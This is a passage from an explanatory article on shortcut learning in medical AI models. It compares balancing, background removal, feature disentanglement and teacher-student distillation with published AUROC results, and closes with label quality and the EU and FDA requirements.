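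Bissoto and colleagues found that removing the background from images improved models' performance on one test set and reduced it on another. They built a "trap set", in which marks such as rulers and ink correlate with cancer in one direction in the training images and in the opposite direction in the test images. A model that relies on the marks will do badly on it. Replacing the background of every image with an average one raised the AUROC of a small network, ResNet-18, from 0.447 to 0.624 on the trap set, but lowered it from 0.722 to 0.705 on ordinary images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy. A larger network gained 0.032 on the trap set and lost 0.061 on the Atlas.

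The background was misleading in the trap set but apparently useful in the Atlas, where the surrounding skin may have provided real evidence. Errors by the software that outlined the Atlas lesions may also have caused some of the loss.

Balancing keeps the whole image but changes how often the model trains on each kind of image. The earlier ruler example had 120 melanomas with a ruler, 80 melanomas without, 80 moles with a ruler and 720 moles without. A developer can repeat the images in the three smaller groups until each group has 720. Melanomas then make up half of the images with a ruler and half of those without, so the ruler no longer helps predict the label.

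After balancing, the model trains on each of the 80 photographs of moles with rulers nine times as often as on each photograph of the other moles, so it may memorise them. It also learns that half of all lesions are melanomas when the true share is 20%, so its probabilities will be too high. The developer can correct this by dividing the predicted odds of melanoma by four, which turns an estimate of 50% into 20%. Balancing also requires somebody to record whether each image contains a ruler, and it can't help if there are no photographs of moles with rulers to repeat.

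For health records, the equivalent of cropping is to use only entries made before anyone suspected the disease. A developer of a sepsis model might end each patient's record just before the first blood culture, antibiotic or other order that suggests a clinician suspected sepsis. Patients without sepsis often have no such order, so the developer also has to choose an end point for them. If their records run until discharge while those of sepsis patients end after a few hours, the model can use record length as a shortcut. Matching the end points of the two groups by time since admission avoids this.

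An early cut-off for the model's input data also removes real evidence. A high lactate result is a sign of serious illness, even though a doctor had to suspect something before ordering the test. The right cut-off depends on what the hospital wants the model to do. A model that warns doctors about patients they haven't noticed can't use the result, but one that helps them interpret tests they have already ordered should.

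### Separating the disease from the shortcut

Other methods leave the inputs alone and change the training. *Feature disentanglement* divides the numbers that a network uses to summarise an image into two sets, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for the shortcut. One part of the network predicts the disease from z₁, and another predicts the shortcut from z₂. Training then minimises

prediction error + λ × D(z₁, z₂),

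where D measures how strongly the two sets are related and λ sets how much this matters. If D reaches zero, z₁ contains nothing that would help to predict z₂.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, February 2026) benchmarked several versions of this method. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and the shortcut was the patient's sex. Müller and Berens chose training images in which sex matched the label 95% of the time, then tested the networks on images in which the pattern was reversed. Another task was to detect drusen, which are deposits under the retina, and the shortcut was a filter that imitated scanner noise.

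The table gives the AUROC for ordinary training, for balancing, and for disentanglement with one measure of D called distance correlation.

| Training method | Chest X-rays, usual test images | Chest X-rays, pattern reversed | Retinal scans, pattern reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Balancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Disentanglement | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

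Müller and Berens recommend combining the two methods. On the retinal scans, the combination was clearly the best of the four. On the chest X-rays, balancing accounted for almost all of the improvement, and the extra 0.01 from combining the methods is smaller than the variation between training runs. Another version of disentanglement, which estimates D with a second network, also reached 0.85 without balancing, but it took 52 minutes to train instead of 3.

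The combination removed more information about sex from z₁ than balancing alone. A simple classifier could tell patients' sex from z₁ with 85% accuracy after ordinary training, 67% after balancing and 54% after the combination, where 50% is chance. But the nearly equal AUROCs suggest that the information left after balancing had little effect on the diagnoses.

These tests used very strong links between the shortcut and the label. The methods generally helped less when the link was weaker, although some improved the chest X-ray results even at 70% to 85%. Links as strong as 95% do occur, as in the early COVID-19 collections. But neither shortcut was a trace left by clinical care, and the researchers knew in advance what to remove. They warn that a model may switch to another shortcut. Removing information about sex can also make a model less accurate when a disease really is more common in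 one sex.

### Training with a specialist teacher

Disentanglement and balancing require a label for the shortcut in every training image. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, tried to avoid this requirement with *distillation*, which trains one network, the student, to match the output of another, the teacher. The teacher learned from a small set of images chosen to be free of the shortcut, and the student learned from the much larger remainder, where the shortcut was present.

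The researchers attached small classifiers to the intermediate layers of both the student and teacher models. The student had to predict the training labels while keeping its probabilities close to the teacher's at each of these layers. A student that became confident too early because it had found an easy shortcut would differ from the teacher and be penalized.

In the main experiments, the teacher received 20% of the data. The researchers added artificial shortcuts to chest X-rays so that they matched the label for pneumothorax perfectly in the student's training images. In the test images below, the shortcuts were equally common in those with and without pneumothorax.

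| Artificial shortcut | Ordinary training, AUROC | With a teacher | Trained on images without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise | 0.489 | 0.689 | 0.709 |
| Square in a fixed place | 0.533 | 0.747 | 0.755 |
| Square in a random place | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.752 |

The student did about as well as a network that had never trained on the shortcut. The student also did well on X-rays from another hospital, with AUROCs of 0.733 to 0.763. Guiding only the final output was much less effective, with an AUROC of 0.640 for the fixed square.

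A teacher model trained on as little as 5% of the data, or 56 skin images, still reduced the student model's reliance on the shortcut. But those images had to be carefully chosen, because the student's results became noticeably worse when the noise or the fixed square appeared in just 5% of the teacher's positive images. Boland and colleagues therefore advise developers to remove the most obvious marks first, such as treatment devices and hospital logos.

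"Clean" here means free of the added noise and squares. The X-rays came from CheXpert and may well include patients with chest drains. Unless somebody removed those images, the teacher could have learned to treat a drain as a sign of a collapsed lung and taught the student to do the same. The network trained without the artificial shortcuts could have the same fault, so matching it doesn't prove that the student recognises a collapsed lung.

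### Results with real rulers and ink

Experiments with real marks on skin images have been less encouraging. In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues tested a method called Learning Not to Learn. It adds a classifier trained to detect a mark, such as a ruler, from the network's internal features, and adjusts those features until the classifier fails. They used seven such classifiers at once, one for each kind of mark they had looked for by hand.

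The method raised ResNet-18's AUROC on the trap set only from 0.447 to 0.514, which is about chance. It helped somewhat on the Atlas images taken through a skin microscope, where AUROC rose from 0.722 to 0.760. But Bissoto and colleagues concluded that such methods were not ready to solve the problem for skin-cancer models.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei suspected that the seven classifiers had interfered with one another. They removed one kind of mark at a time, using networks they had deliberately trained on skewed data, and tested the networks on the lesions that Winkler and colleagues had photographed with and without ink. For ink, the best method raised the AUROC from 0.902 to 0.957, compared with 0.990 for the original network on the unmarked lesions. For rulers, it raised the AUROC from 0.831 to 0.958, compared with 0.999 for the original network on unmarked lesions.

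Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei also tried to remove information about the camera, which they inferred from image size. A method that helped one network could harm another. On photographs from a Korean hospital, one method raised the AUROC of ResNeXt-101 from 0.768 to 0.857 but lowered that of the similar ResNet-101 from 0.704 to 0.617.

The newer results show that developers can greatly weaken one strong shortcut they have identified, or avoid it if they have a clean set of images. They don't overturn the 2020 finding, because the clues nobody has identified remain, and Bissoto and colleagues suspected those were the main ones.

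### Why the labels must come first

Even a perfect method for removing shortcuts would not correct wrong labels. Disentanglement can't correct them because it measures a model's error against the recorded label. A specialist teacher model can't either if the small, clean set of images it learns from contains the same missed diagnoses.

Removing a trace of care, such as the record of test orders, can hide a labeling problem. In the example of typical and atypical symptoms, a model trained with this record will correctly estimate the risk of tested patients at 10% in both groups. Without it, the model will estimate the risk at 9% for patients with typical symptoms and 3% for those with atypical symptoms. Developers should therefore use the record to correct the labels before withholding it from the model.

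### What regulators ask for

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act covers both the labels and the inputs in data used to develop high-risk systems, which include most diagnostic software that needs outside approval as a medical device. Developers must document how they collected and labeled their data and what they assume the data measure, and they must look for biases that could affect people's health. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. The Act doesn't say how many experts should read a scan or how long follow-up should last.

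These duties don't apply yet. An amendment moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the evidence for each device instead of setting one general standard for training labels. Its draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that developers explain how they established the reference standard. If clinicians supplied it, developers should state how many clinicians took part, what their qualifications were and how their readings were combined. Such guidance is not binding.

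Many devices reach the American market because their makers show them to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If both were tested against the same kind of clinical reading, a new device can meet this standard and still miss the same patients as the older one.
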